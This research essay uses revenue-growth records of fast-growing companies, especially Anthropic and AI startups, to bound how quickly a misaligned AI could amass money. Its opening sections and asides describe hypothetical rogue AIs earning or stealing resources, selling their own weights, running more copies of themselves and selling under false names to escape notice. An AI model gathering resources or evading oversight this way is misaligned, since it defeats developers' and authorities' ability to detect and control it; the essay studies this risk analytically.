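# How fast the fastest-growing companies made money, and what that implies for an AI gathering resources

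## The question, and how company growth is measured

People who study the risks of advanced AI sometimes ask how long a misaligned AI, acting for itself and starting with almost nothing, would need to make hundreds of millions of dollars. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. One way to estimate the answer is to look at the companies whose revenue grew fastest and treat their pace as an upper bound, which the AI would be at least very unlikely to exceed.

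Money matters in these scenarios because of what it buys. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of an AI whose job is to clean a factory, which is more likely to succeed if it can amass the supplies it needs. The same is true of an AI with a goal that no human values. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes AIs with roughly human skills that earn money and use it to buy or rent hardware, so that they can run more copies of themselves. Karnofsky admits that the speed is hard to judge, but finds it "quite possible for them to amass huge amounts of resources quickly". The speed matters because an AI that needed ten years to gather $100 million would give banks, police and its own developers a long time to notice, while one that needed a few months might not.

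There is no record of an AI doing this on anything like that scale, so a forecaster has to rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to predict a new one. Companies are an obvious candidate because they also start small and there are dated records of their revenue. *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, uses this method to assess whether OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would meet its projection of raising revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI searched fifty years of US company history and found no firm whose revenue had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Taking the "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, it concluded that OpenAI would "probably not" meet the projection.

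The inference about a misaligned AI has much the same shape:

1. Very many people have tried to build fast-growing companies, and the records are the best results among all those attempts.
2. The companies that set the records had advantages that an AI acting alone would lack, such as staff, a reputation, investors' money and a legal identity (a registered entity with known owners that can sign contracts, hold accounts and be sued).
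3. So an AI starting from almost nothing would gather money no faster than those companies did.

Writers on escaped AI systems have described some of the advantages such a system would lack. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* imagines an advanced model, Alice, that could sell a copy of itself to a rival of its developer. The rival might struggle to win customers who already know the developer, the law might protect the developer's property, and buyers might distrust a rogue machine. But Alice would still have its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The essay naively values these at the trillion dollars it took to produce them, then lowers that estimate to account for competition from a second seller.

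*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a legal entity for AI agents called the "A-corp". One worry is that an A-corp would give a misaligned AI resources it could not easily gather otherwise. The paper's reply is that an AI without one would still want resources and would look for them in less visible ways. Company growth records are relevant to an AI that sells things openly to customers, but they are poor evidence about less visible methods such as theft. The conclusion also depends on whether an AI's own advantages would outweigh the ones it lacks.

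### What "revenue" can mean

Growth records mix several measures of revenue, and the differences are large enough to change who holds a record. An invented company makes them easier to see. Quillbrook sells software that reads invoices. Customers pay a monthly subscription, plus a fee for every page above an allowance. Its sales in 2025, in millions of dollars, were:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
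|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 10.0 |

The twelve months add up to $46.6 million. This is Quillbrook's **recognised revenue** for the year, the revenue that accounting rules allow it to count in that period. A company counts subscription revenue as it delivers the service, rather than when the customer pays. If a customer pays $120,000 at the start of December for a year's service, the company counts only $10,000 of it in December.

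**Run-rate revenue** is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually the latest month's revenue times twelve. Quillbrook's $10 million in December gives a run rate of $120 million, so in January it can announce that it has passed $100 million "annualised", even though its sales for all of 2025 were less than half that.

Fast growth produces such a gap by itself. Dong Jing (董静), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the 2025 recognised revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $4.6 billion. Its published run rate had by then passed $9 billion. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defends Anthropic's run rates against people who dismiss them because they come from the company. He points out that the figures appeared in fundraising announcements, and that lying to investors who have just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud.

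A run rate can mislead because the chosen month may not be typical. Suppose $1 million of Quillbrook's December sales came from one customer clearing a backlog of old invoices. That job will not recur, but it adds $12 million to the run rate. In a larger example that Willison takes from the news site Axios, a consultant's client reportedly spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to set usage limits, which would add $6 billion to a run rate based on that month. Seasonal sales can also distort a run rate. OpenAI's finance chief put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping spike, compared with $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

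Companies also choose their own formula. According to a Reuters Breakingviews description that Willison (2026) quotes in a separate post, Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies that by 13, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. For Quillbrook, with $7 million of subscriptions and $3 million of page fees in December, this gives about $119 million if the fees came in evenly through the month. The choice of formula hardly matters here compared with the assumption, built into both versions, that the page fees will continue.

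**Annual recurring revenue** (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date, so it should exclude usage fees. Quillbrook's $7 million a month in subscriptions gives it an ARR of $84 million at the end of December. By this measure, it has not reached $100 million. Carta's *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* also classes usage fees as non-recurring revenue, because there is "no guarantee this is happening next month". It does not count unpaid pilots or non-binding letters of intent as revenue at all.

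Companies and journalists use ARR more loosely in practice. The Information, a technology news site, describes the usual calculation as the past month's subscription revenue times twelve, and says startups keep finding new ways to inflate it. One way is to report "contracted ARR", which Palazzolo, in *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR*, describes as revenue that could come from signed contracts once the startup delivers the product. If a hospital chain has agreed to pay Quillbrook $2 million a month from March, Quillbrook's contracted ARR is already $108 million in December, which puts it past the line again. Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reports that founders and investors now question whether companies separate active business from contracts that have produced no sales. Journalists also use "ARR" for any annualised figure,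 including usage fees.

Companies also differ in how they count a reseller's share of sales. Say that $4 million of Quillbrook's December sales went through a cloud provider's online marketplace, and that the provider kept a quarter. Under **gross reporting**, Quillbrook counts the full $10 million that customers paid. Under **net reporting**, it subtracts the provider's $1 million, so December revenue is $9 million and the run rate is $108 million. US accounting rules permit either method, depending on the company's role in the sale, such as whether it controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can change the reported figure. When a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only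 its own share of certain partner sales. In September 2026, Axios and other news outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, which was an attempt to restate its sales by Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion.

None of these measures includes the cost of earning the money. **Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. In December, Quillbrook paid $4.5 million for servers, customer support and the AI model behind its software. Its gross margin is 50% on net revenue of $9 million. On gross revenue of $10 million, the margin is 45% if Quillbrook counts the marketplace's share as a direct cost, and 55% if it counts that share as a selling expense. In all three cases, Quillbrook has $4.5 million left after paying the marketplace and the suppliers.

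Salaries, advertising, rent and tax cost another $3.5 million, leaving $1 million. Quillbrook set aside $600,000 of that for the minimum amount of computing it has promised to buy next year. It therefore added $400,000 in December to its **kept resources**, the money left after costs and obligations that the owner is free to spend. If it lost $6 million earlier in the year, it kept nothing from 2025 as a whole, despite a run rate of $120 million.

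For an AI gathering resources, the relevant measure is how much a company keeps, which companies rarely announce. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows how much this can differ from revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and a cost of only $2.4 billion for serving customers. But the company spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and had committed to at least $475 billion of future purchases. A company's bank balance is not a reliable measure either, because it can include money from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and held $131 billion, nearly all of which must be investors' money, since cash flow in the half-year was $3.9 billion.

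### Where the count starts

"Time to $100 million" needs a starting date as well as a measure. Suppose Quillbrook's founders registered the company in January 2022 and put the product on sale in January 2024, and its run rate passed $1 million that April and $100 million in December 2025. Reaching $100 million took 47 months from founding, 23 from launch and 20 from the $1 million run rate. A company that wants to look fast will prefer the later starting dates, and a list of records compiled from companies' own announcements, without adjusting them, will mix the three.

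No starting date is quite right for the question about AI. Counting from the founding includes two years of writing software, which a capable AI might do much faster. Counting from the first $1 million leaves out the period when a newcomer has no customers or track record, which is where the AI would begin.

The growth of new products inside existing companies is even harder to compare. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) compares OpenAI's advertising business, then at a run rate of $1 billion, with the early years of Google and Facebook. Those companies had to build their audiences during those years, while OpenAI began selling advertisements to the audience ChatGPT already had.

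Thresholds can mislead in the same way. Nvidia, the chip designer, took eight years to grow from $10 billion of revenue to $100 billion, but Epoch AI points out that almost all the growth came in two years near the end, from a base of about $28 billion. Nvidia would count as one of the fastest growers ever if the starting threshold were $28 billion instead of $10 billion.

Doubling time, the time revenue takes to double at a given growth rate, avoids part of this problem because it needs no threshold:

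doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(R1/R0)

Here R0 is revenue at the start, R1 is revenue at the end, T is the number of months between them and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes steady compound growth. If revenue doubles every D months, then R1 = R0 × 2^(T/D), and solving for D gives the formula above. Quillbrook's monthly sales went from $1 million in January to $10 million in December, so T is 11 and R1/R0 is 10. The doubling time is 11 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 3.3 months. Without the backlog job, the doubling time would be 3.5 months.

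The result applies only to the period measured. At the same pace, Quillbrook's run rate would reach about $1.5 billion after one more year and $18 billion after two, which is too much to expect of a company that reads invoices.

### Three things a bound can mean

A hard limit is a value that nothing can exceed, however capable it is. For example, a seller cannot take in more money than its customers have. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates "very naively" that if leading AI companies kept tripling their revenue every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. Either the growth slows before then or, they say, AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy, so even this limit could move. In both cases, the limit is far above a few hundred million dollars.

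A ceiling under present conditions holds only while those conditions last. If Quillbrook sold only to hospitals, and every hospital took four months to check a new supplier, Quillbrook could not get a paying customer in its first four months, however talented its staff. If hospitals then started using software that finished the check in a day, the ceiling would rise even though Quillbrook had not changed.

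A benchmark is the best result so far. It helps in judging whether a forecast is ordinary or bold, but the next contender may beat it. Epoch AI's search for a company whose revenue had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years produced a benchmark that was soon out of date. By August 2026, You and Bye wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private firms, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $80 billion ten months later in its profile *Anthropic*. These are run rates, whereas Epoch AI compared full years, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they make clear that the older record was not a limit.

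Company growth records alone provide only benchmarks. Concluding that an AI would be "no faster" requires at least a ceiling on growth under present conditions, and one that applies to AIs as well as to companies. The inference therefore begins with the number of attempts. If a great many able and well-funded founders have tried to grow as fast as they could, and none has beaten a certain pace, then something in the way customers buy and suppliers deliver probably limits growth. An AI would lack advantages that companies have, which is the reason to think the same ceiling, or a lower one, would apply to it.

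## Time to $100 million a year across generations of software companies

Salesforce, an early seller of software by subscription, took about five years to reach $100 million a year. Lovable, whose AI product builds websites and apps from text prompts, says it took eight months. Growth has clearly sped up since Salesforce's early years, but part of the difference comes from what companies measure and when they start counting.

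Salesforce started in 1999, and its revenue was $96 million in the year to January 2004 and $176 million the year after. Slack, the workplace messaging service, launched in February 2014 and had revenue of $105 million in the year to January 2017. These are audited figures for recognised revenue over a full year. Newer companies usually announce a run rate or ARR, which passes $100 million nearly six months sooner if revenue is doubling every year.

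Sacra's *Cursor's Developer-Led Rapid Growth* names Ramp, Deel and Wiz as the record holders for reaching $100 million a year before Cursor, an AI code editor. Ramp issues company cards, Deel handles payroll for staff in other countries, and Wiz sells cloud security. Sacra gives 18 months for Wiz and about 12 for Cursor. The usual figures for Ramp and Deel are 24 and 20 months, but it is unclear when those counts start. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, took seven quarters, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI初创公司收入加速狂飙 最快4个月ARR翻倍* (2026).

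| Company | Year reached | Counted from | Months to $100 million | Doubling time from $1 million (months) | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 2004 | Founding | About 60 | – | Company, audited |
| Slack | 2017 | Launch | About 35 | – | Company, audited |
| Ramp | 2022 | $1 million (assumed) | 24 | 3.6 | Widely repeated, unaudited |
| Deel | 2022 | $1 million (assumed) | 20 | 3.0 | Widely repeated, unaudited |
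| Wiz | 2022 | $1 million ARR | 18 | 2.7 | Sacra, unaudited |
| Cursor | 2025 | $1 million ARR | 12 | 1.8 | Sacra, unaudited |
| Sierra | 2025 | Unclear | About 21 | – | 中财网, unaudited |
| Lovable | 2025 | $1 million ARR | 8 | 1.2 | Company, unaudited |

Growing from $1 million to $100 million takes 6.64 doublings. Salesforce's revenue rose from $5.4 million in the year to January 2001 to $96 million three years later, doubling every 8.7 months. Lovable reportedly grew about seven times as fast.

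### Records with more than one starting date

At least three times have been published for how long Cursor took to reach $100 million of ARR. Asplund, in *Cursor at $100M ARR*, counts 12 months from the first $1 million of ARR. Asplund also puts Cursor at $65 million about 19 months after its public launch in April 2023, so it took longer than that to get from launch to $100 million. The payments company Stripe, in its 2025 annual letter, gives three years, presumably counting from Cursor's founding. By that count, Cursor took about as long as Slack did from its launch.

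Sources also differ on when Lovable's eight months began. *AI startup Lovable hits $100M ARR in eight months* (Çıtak, 2025) counts from the launch, while the company's own announcement, quoted in *Lovable becomes fastest growing software startup in history*, counts from its first $1 million of ARR. Both can be roughly right if Lovable reached $1 million within weeks of launching, which is plausible because Stripe reports that it had reached $17 million after three months. Counting from the company's founding in 2023 would give at least a year and a half.

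Lovable's growth also slowed, which the average doubling time doesn't show. If the three-month and eight-month counts both began at about $1 million, Lovable's ARR doubled every 0.7 months until it reached $17 million, then every 2 months until it reached $100 million. Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* (2026), a talk that repeats figures announced by companies, puts Lovable's ARR at $400 million eight months later, a doubling every 4 months. So an AI that kept up Lovable's average pace all the way to $100 million would be sustaining a growth rate that Lovable had fallen below well before reaching that amount.

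Reports of accelerating growth need the same check, because a company can add dollars faster while its percentage growth slows. 中财网 cites Glean, which sells AI search for companies' internal data, as an example of acceleration. Glean took nine months to go from $100 million to $200 million of ARR, then six to reach $300 million. But the second step was a 50% increase, and at that rate ARR would take 10.3 months to double, up from nine. Sierra did speed up. It took seven quarters to reach its first $100 million, then two to double to $200 million.

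Bolt, another product for building software from prompts, started faster than Lovable, reaching $20 million of ARR in two months, according to Stripe. Lovable's own slowdown is a reason not to extrapolate from that figure to a time to $100 million. Stripe also said in its 2026 talk that Gamma, which makes an AI tool for slides and websites, reached $100 million in its "first year", but did not explain when that year began. A time close to a full year would still be slower than Lovable's.

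Other well-known AI companies took much longer. According to The Recursive's *How sales-led B2B AI companies are reaching $100M in revenue so fast*, Glean took three years to reach $100 million. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, went from zero to $195 million of ARR in 36 months. Two or three years is therefore more typical than eight months, even among successful AI companies that sell to businesses.

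### What Stripe's medians measure

Individual records depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Stripe's data are more useful because Stripe processes the payments and can see when the money arrives. In the letter, Stripe compares the 100 AI companies with the most revenue on its platform in 2024 with the 100 software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies that had the most in 2018. SaaS companies sell subscriptions to software that customers use over the internet. The median time to the milestone was 24 months for the AI companies and 37 months for the SaaS companies.

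The milestone was $5 million of annualised revenue. FF News' *Stripe’s Total Payment Volume Reaches $1.4t*, which carries Stripe's press release, uses the same threshold, reporting that leading AI startups reached $5 million of ARR 13 months faster than comparable earlier companies. But TBPN Digest's *Stripe data shows AI companies reaching $100M ARR in 24 months* (2025) gives the two medians as times to $100 million. This can't be right, because it would mean that half of the leading AI companies had reached $100 million in 24 months or less, when Stripe was presenting Cursor's three years as an example of record speed.

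Stripe's choice of companies also affects the result, because both groups consist of companies that had already succeeded. The medians measure how long those companies took and don't describe a typical startup. A company that sold AI software for two years, never passed $200,000 and closed would not be in the sample.

The comparison between the groups is also biased because slow-growing AI companies had less time to become large enough to be included. A company that started selling subscription software in 2010 and took 60 months to reach $5 million would get there in 2015 and have three more years to grow into the 2018 group. A company that started selling an AI product in January 2023 and took just as long wouldn't reach $5 million until 2028, so it is very unlikely to appear in the 2024 group. Any company that began selling after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had at most 25 months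 before the end of 2024, which is close to the AI group's median. Some of the AI companies are older, but the bias still makes the AI group look faster relative to the SaaS group than it would if both had the same time to grow.

Stripe had released an earlier version of the comparison, using data up to July 2024. Indie Hackers, a site for startup founders, reports these medians:

| Annual revenue | AI companies | SaaS companies |
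|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 11 months | 15 months |
| $30 million | About 20 months | Over 60 months |

Wing, a venture capital firm, counts from a company's first sale. It reports that the AI companies went from $1 million to $30 million five times as fast as the SaaS companies. That figure appears to come from subtracting the median time to reach $1 million from the median time to reach $30 million, which gives about 9 months for the AI companies and 45 for the SaaS companies.

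These figures are hard to reconcile with the later ones, because the median AI company can't have taken 20 months to reach $30 million and 24 months to reach $5 million if both figures describe the same companies from the same starting date. The $30 million median probably covers only the companies that had reached $30 million, which would be the fastest in the group. If so, subtracting the $1 million median from it compares different sets of companies. The result is also suspicious, because going from $1 million to $30 million in 9 months means doubling every 1.8 months, which would make the median company as fast as Cursor.

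Sources also disagree about how Stripe chose the earlier AI group. Indie Hackers describes it as the 100 highest-grossing private AI companies on Stripe, and Wing as the 100 fastest-growing. The difference matters because a group chosen for fast growth would show fast growth however the rest of the industry had done. The wording of Stripe's letter suggests that it chose the companies by revenue.

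Leading AI companies probably do grow faster than leading SaaS companies did. The gap in time to reach $1 million is modest, at 11 months versus 15. The fivefold difference above that level is much less reliable.

### How rare such growth is

Most new companies never get near the revenue from which the records are counted. Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* reports that 20% of startups that incorporate through Stripe Atlas, a service for setting up companies, find a first paying customer within 30 days. Y Combinator, a programme that picks startups for their promise, had about 200 companies in its winter 2026 group. Its head, Garry Tan, said that 14 of them had reached $1 million of ARR by the day they presented to investors, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers Behind the “Strongest Batch”*. That is about 7%, up from a historical 2–3%.

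Established companies grow far more slowly. The National Center for the Middle Market studies US companies with revenue between $10 million and $1 billion, about 3% of all US businesses. The fastest-growing fifth of them increased revenue by 24.5% a year over five years in the 2010s. At that rate, revenue doubles in 38 months.

Mauboussin (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, has the most detailed figures on how sales growth varies between companies. Mauboussin took the 1,000 largest companies in the world by market value since 1950, adjusted their sales for inflation, and calculated how many grew at each rate over periods of one to ten years. The highest category is growth of more than 45% a year:

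| Period | All companies | Starting sales under $325 million | Starting sales over $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 years | 2.5% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 1.3% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fast growth is rarer among bigger companies and over longer periods. Growth of over 100% a year is extremely rare among technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue, according to You and Bye.

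Even the highest category in Mauboussin's table includes growth that is slow compared with the startup records. A company growing by 45% a year doubles in about 22 months and needs more than twelve years to go from $1 million to $100 million. Lovable's average pace would multiply revenue by a thousand if it lasted a full year. Both growth rates fall in the same row of the table, so it can show that growth like Lovable's is very rare but not how rare.

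Growth also varied widely among the smallest companies in the data. Over one year, the median was 12.1%, but the average was 61% and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 821%. A few companies must have multiplied their sales many times over, so a bell curve describes the extremes poorly. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) shows the same problem in newer data on US public companies from 1950 to 2024. About one in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year, where a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict almost none. A forecaster using a bell curve would therefore be too quick to dismiss a claim of very fast growth as impossible.

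Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up to that paper, finds that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there through mergers and acquisitions, so growth from winning customers alone is even rarer at the top than the base rates suggest. An AI with little money could not buy companies to increase its sales.

A period of fast growth is also not strong evidence that more will follow. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) found that few companies sustained high growth over the long term, and that long-term earnings growth persisted no more than chance would predict. The study covers publicly traded companies, whose earnings may behave differently from a startup's first sales.

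Base rates can change, as Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledge, and there are signs that this one is changing. Stripe reports that twice as many companies reached $10 million of ARR within three months of launching in 2025 as in 2024. It does not give the number, so this could be a rise from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. According to the Stripe talk, the revenue of the top AI companies on its platform grew 120% in 2025 and 175% in the first part of 2026. If the 175% is an annual rate, their revenue was doubling about every 8 months. That is very fast by Mauboussin's standards, but less than a sixth of Lovable's average pace on the way to $100 million.

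### Biases in the published records

Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that has lost its failures, affects even Mauboussin's data. The ten-year figures include only companies that lasted ten years, and about half of public companies cease to exist within ten years of listing, most often through a merger or takeover. Mauboussin calls the resulting bias modest. A larger limitation for the question about AI is that a company must already be among the world's 1,000 most valuable to enter the sample. Even the group with sales under $325 million consists of companies that investors already valued highly.

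Lists of record startups leave out almost all of the thousands of companies that tried and fell short. Readers therefore can't use these lists to estimate the chance that a particular new seller will reach $100 million in a year. They can still use them to find the fastest pace so far, because adding slower companies wouldn't change the fastest entry.

The fastest known pace could still be too low if faster companies are missing from the data. A profitable company with no outside investors has little reason to announce its revenue, and a company that makes money illegally has good reason to hide it. The fastest published pace is therefore only the fastest among companies that wanted publicity or had to disclose their results.

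Self-reporting pushes in the other direction, because looking fast can help a company attract customers, staff and investment. A week after raising $200 million from investors, Lovable announced that it had reached $100 million a year and called itself the fastest-growing startup in the world. Other organisations then repeat such figures, which makes them look better supported than they are. In Stripe's talk, for example, the speaker says that Lovable and Cursor "reported" or "announced" their figures, and does not claim to have checked them against Stripe's payment data.

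Auditors check revenue over a financial period and don't normally certify the day a run rate passed $100 million. Later audited accounts could show that a company had sustained that level of sales, but they might not show the exact month it got there.

Exaggerated revenue would probably change these times less than the choice of starting date does. If Lovable's true ARR was only $70 million when it announced $100 million, its doubling time was 1.3 months instead of 1.2. At the slower pace of its last five months, it would have needed about one more month to reach $100 million, for a total of nine. Counting from Cursor's founding instead of its first $1 million increases its time from 12 months to three years.

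## Anthropic and OpenAI: the fastest growth at the largest scale

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even if the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, eleven times the 2025 figure. OpenAI has grown more slowly but also takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. However, neither company was especially quick to get from its founding to $100 million in annual revenue, and a misaligned AI would begin at that early stage.

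### Anthropic from founding to prospectus

Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Sacra, Anthropic raised $124 million that May, mainly for research into reliable and steerable AI. It released its first product, Claude, in March 2023, so for about two years it spent investors' money and had nothing to sell.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024. That was ten months after Claude's release, a pace similar to Lovable's and Cursor's. It was also about three years after Anthropic's founding, the same as Stripe's figure for Cursor.

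Growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's sped up in 2026. Its run rate doubled about every 3.1 months in 2024, when it reached $1 billion, and every 3.8 months in 2025, when it reached $9 billion. In the first seven months of 2026 it doubled every 2.5 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, seems to have expected slower growth. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted, he said that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's "a year from now". Anthropic's quarterly revenue was ahead by the second quarter of 2026.

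Until that autumn, outsiders had to rely mostly on run rates and leaks. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a prospectus containing its accounts. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures a week later. The table compares recognised revenue from the filing with the published run rates, in billions of dollars. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the full year's revenue minus revenue for the first nine months.

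| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Doubling time at that pace (months) | Recognised revenue × 4 | Published run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | – | – | 5.6 | – |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | About 47% | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9 (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 132% | 2.5 | 18.9 | 30 (early April) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 2.3 | 46.2 | 47 (May) |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 5.4 | 67.8 | 65 (end of July) |

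The run rates are consistent with recognised revenue. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that its run rate had passed $47 billion in May, near the middle of the second quarter. Multiplying that quarter's recognised revenue by four gives $46 billion. The $30 billion run rate is far above the first quarter's annualised revenue of $18.9 billion, but Anthropic announced it after the quarter had ended, and sales had been more than doubling every three months.

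### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The third quarter was also the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026). But Anthropic was also growing about 47% a quarter at the end of 2025, so the first half of 2026 may have been the exception.

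The run rates suggest a sharper slowdown than the quarterly totals do. A quarter's revenue reflects average sales over its three months, so the third-quarter figure includes the effect of growth in May and June. Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July, and Sacra estimates that it was $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace it would take ten months to double. In October, sources still expected it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, which would require growth to speed up again.

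Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, which overstates the effect of the cuts if lower prices led customers to use more. Mowshowitz mainly blames the models, saying that users disliked several releases in the Opus line, Anthropic's main models for coding and office work, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Computing capacity may also have been tight, since *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of it at short notice during the quarter.

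### What produced the growth

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, argues in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* that customers pay more for a better model because mistakes are expensive. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt at a task and succeeds half the time, while a better one costs $2 and succeeds nine times out of ten. If finding each failure takes $5 worth of a programmer's time, a finished task costs $7 on average with the cheap model and about $2.80 with the better one.

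But a lead in quality can disappear quickly. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new releases come out. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI's business sales more than doubled in the third quarter, while Anthropic slowed. Customers like these might try an unknown newcomer's model if it were clearly better, but they could leave just as easily when a rival caught up.

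Coding was the most important use. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes calls Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and tests software, the "biggest catalyst" of Anthropic's growth. Claude Code's revenue run rate passed $1 billion within six months of its general release in May 2025, according to Futurum Group, and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Reaching $1 billion took about nine months from the first preview in February 2025.

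On either count, Claude Code reached $1 billion in about the time Lovable took to reach $100 million. But when Claude Code went on sale, Anthropic already had the model, the computing capacity, a known name and business customers. Claude Code's record is therefore evidence of how fast a capable agent can sell once those things are in place. Its sales were also only part of Anthropic's total, which had been $9 billion two months before Claude Code reached $2.5 billion. Anthropic also earns money from coding by selling its models to the makers of other coding tools, including Cursor.

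Usage-based pricing meant that Anthropic earned more as customers used its models more. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who pay for what they use, and 21% from subscriptions. It charges these usage-based customers by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens that it reads and $20 per million that it writes. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 therefore costs about 1.4 cents. A coding agent that reads 2 million tokens of software and writes 100,000 costs $10 before discounts, or about 700 times as much. Anthropic's revenue can therefore multiply without new customers if existing ones move from asking questions to handing over whole tasks.

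This seems to have happened on a large scale. Sacra reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025. If the two figures cover similar periods, around three-quarters of the revenue came from customers who were already paying a year before. A newcomer has to win its customers first, so Anthropic's pace in 2026 is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could make its first sales.

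The same pricing makes the revenue less secure. Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

### Cloud marketplaces and large customers

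Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A company that already rents servers from Amazon can buy Claude through Amazon too, without setting up a new supplier from scratch. This matters most to large companies, whose checks on new suppliers can be slow.

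Anthropic pays for the access. Its cloud partners get about 16% of each dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis carried by KSL. On half of the $16.3 billion from January to June, that would be about $1.3 billion. The three cloud companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and, to varying degrees, compete with it. An AI selling under a false name might be able to copy Anthropic's prices or product, but it would find it much harder to get three of the world's largest companies to act as its resellers.

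Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on large accounts:

| Customers | Share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest | About 25% | First nine months of 2026 |
| About 11,900 that each brought in at least $100,000 | 74% | Year to September 2026 |
| About 40 million smaller customers | 26% | Year to September 2026 |

The five largest customers spent about $1.7 billion each on average in nine months, although none accounted for more than 10% of revenue. Their combined share of revenue had fallen to 21% by the third quarter. The 40 million small customers paid an average of about $230 over the year. Fried also reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic made up less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses, so they could increase their spending many times over before it became a major cost.

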